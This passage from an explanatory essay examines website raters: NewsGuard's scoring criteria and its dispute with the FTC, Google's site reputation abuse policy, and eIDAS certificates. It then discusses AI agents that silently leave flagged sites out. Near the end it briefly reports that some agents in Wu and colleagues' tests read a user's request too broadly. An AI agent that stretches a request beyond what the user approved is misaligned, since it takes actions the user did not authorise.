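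The company publishes its criteria. Its analysts award all or none of the points for each one.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
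| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

It is fairly easy to check whether a site names its owner. The first two criteria, worth 40 points together, require more judgement about what is false, misleading or responsible. NewsGuard asks publishers for comment before it publishes criticism of them. A site can raise its score by changing its practices, but NewsGuard decides whether the change is enough.

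Critics accuse the company of bias against conservatives. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, has said that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets and led advertising boycotts that may have broken antitrust law. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has called it part of a "censorship cartel". The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has published comparisons in which left-leaning outlets scored much higher on average than right-leaning ones.

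NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* records both the accusations and the reply.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the ratings are biased. A difference in average scores could come from biased analysts or from real differences in how the outlets work. Complaints from both left and right don't prove fairness, because a biased rater would still give low scores to some outlets on the side it favoured. A better test would have reviewers with different politics apply the criteria to the same articles without seeing the outlets' names.

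### The FTC's inquiry and merger order

On 20 May 2025, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's documents back to its founding in 2018, including communications, methods and the identities of the sites it had rated. NewsGuard says it handed over more than 41,000 pages. The FTC presented this as an antitrust investigation, but NewsGuard (2026) called it a pretext for punishing a news organisation.

The FTC was also reviewing Omnicom's purchase of the Interpublic Group, which would create the world's largest advertising agency. The FTC alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated to keep advertisements off certain websites. Daniel Guarnera, an FTC official, argued that coordination against disfavoured political views could distort public debate as well as competition. In September, the FTC (2025) announced a final order that stops Omnicom from steering advertising money based on publishers' political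 views unless an individual client expressly asks it to.

Besides political views, the order covers views about whether news reports are true and whether a publisher meets journalistic standards "established or set by a Third Party". That describes what NewsGuard does, and NewsGuard says the order effectively prohibits Omnicom from using its services. The FTC says the order preserves each advertiser's choice. An advertiser can still ask for a ratings service, but an agency can't apply one to all its clients by default, and a rater gets much of its influence from default use.

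NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that the FTC's demand for documents and the merger condition violated its constitutional rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. The FTC denied retaliating and said that NewsGuard had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks (Foretek (2026), in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*). On 16 April the FTC dropped the demand because three other advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had accepted nearly the same conditions as Omnicom in settlements with it. NewsGuard responded that these settlements worsened the harm to its business.

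Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. Her decision didn't settle whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October an appeals panel questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The panel seems not to have ruled since.

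In a similar case, a judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, after finding a retaliatory motive. At the appeal hearing, the FTC's lawyer called the inquiry "a serious investigation into collusive conduct" (Claims Journal, *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says*, 2026).

The two sides disagree about who is abusing power, but the dispute shows how a government can put political pressure on a rater through its customers. It can make large customers afraid, or legally unable, to use the scores, without closing the rater or changing a score. A government could also press raters to mark down publishers it dislikes, which would be harder for outsiders to detect if the criteria depended on judgement.

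### Google's rule on borrowed reputation

Search engines can reduce a site's traffic without blocking it, by moving it down the results. In March 2024, Google announced a policy against "site reputation abuse". For example, a newspaper might let a coupon company publish pages under its domain, where they rank highly because of the newspaper's reputation. In November 2024, Google widened the policy to cover such pages even when the newspaper's own staff helped produce them.

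Publishers complain that Google is penalising a legitimate way to pay for journalism. They depend on Google for readers, but didn't choose it to judge their sites. Google also sells advertising, so it might gain when readers find products through its ads instead of a newspaper's shopping pages. A publisher can remove or change the pages and ask Google to reconsider, but Google decides the appeal.

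Google defends the policy by saying that companies pay to use a trusted site's name and push better pages down the search results. It says the policy protects users and smaller sites that compete on quality, and that a German court rejected a similar complaint.

On 13 November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting publishers for carrying commercial partners' content. The Commission has not thereby found that Google broke the law. It is investigating under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat businesses fairly, and said it aimed to finish within 12 months. If it finds a violation, it can fine Google up to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

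Google's concern also applies to agents. If an agent trusts every page on a newspaper's domain, the newspaper can in effect rent out that trust. But the publishers' objection applies too, because a rater that demotes the whole domain would hide good journalism along with the coupons.

### Certificates that browsers must recognise

In the European Union, governments have taken away some of browser makers' freedom to choose raters. Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation, an electronic identity law that took effect in May 2024, requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which identify the person or company behind a site. Certificate authorities that meet EU standards issue these certificates under the supervision of national governments. Browsers must also display the identity in a way users can easily understand.

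Supporters argue that people should be able to see who runs a site, and that a few mostly American browser makers shouldn't have the final say over European certificates. European certificate authorities would also gain customers, since browsers could no longer ignore their product.

Hundreds of security researchers, along with Mozilla and other organisations, objected to the draft in 2023. They feared that a government could use an authority under its supervision to intercept web traffic, as an intruder had done with DigiNotar's certificates. They also warned that the draft would stop browser makers from adding stricter security checks or quickly removing an authority they distrusted.

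The final law partly addresses these objections. Under its introductory text, browser makers remain free to decide how to protect encrypted traffic. One technical approach uses an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate qualified certificate for identity. A browser maker may also take precautions against particular certificates if it has substantiated security concerns. It must report those concerns, and a national supervisor investigates. If the supervisor lets the certificate authority keep its status, the supervisor asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

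This lets a certificate authority appeal to someone other than the browser maker that rejected it. It may also weaken the threat of removal, which has helped discipline certificate authorities. Much depends on how quickly supervisors act and how much evidence they demand.

Like Extended Validation certificates, these certificates could help agents check a company's identity. Browser makers have a duty to recognise them, but it is less clear whether that duty covers an agent that fetches pages with its own software. Recognising a certificate also doesn't require an agent to buy from the site.

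### When an agent leaves a site out

A person who sees a browser warning knows that the site exists, and can click past the warning or write to the owner. An agent may choose another site and never mention the one it avoided. Immich's developers heard from users whose own copies of the software had started showing warnings, but they might have received no complaints if agents had encountered the warnings instead.

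A large shop would notice the missing orders quickly, but a small one might not. Suppose the pump shop usually gets two orders a week from agents. If customers order independently, about 13.5% of weeks would have no such orders by chance, and two empty weeks in a row would happen 1.8% of the time. The owner might need two weeks to suspect a problem, and still wouldn't know which list was responsible.

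Agents could also treat a malware warning, a dispute about drug imports and a low score for journalism as the same reason to leave a site out, but these judgements are very different and shouldn't all have that effect. It makes sense for the browser to block a site over a malware warning. In the other two cases, the agent could tell the user that it found the site, who objects to it and why.

Letting users override a warning would restore some of the choice people have in a browser. But an agent might interpret an override too broadly, as some agents in Wu and colleagues' tests did with the user's original request. An override would be safer if the user had to see the specific warning and then approve the named site.

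Site owners would also need a way to check their status. AI developers could offer a page where an owner enters a domain and sees which list, if any, makes agents avoid it, why, and how to appeal. Fraudsters could use the same page to test new sites, so developers might require proof of control over the domain and limit how many domains one person can look up.

Raters can give a news site advance notice of a score change, so that it can answer criticism first, without putting readers in much danger. A fraudulent shop could use that time to take more orders or move to a new domain. When raters suspect fraud, it would be safer to block the site first, review any appeal quickly, and have a person check any site that the system flags again after clearing it.
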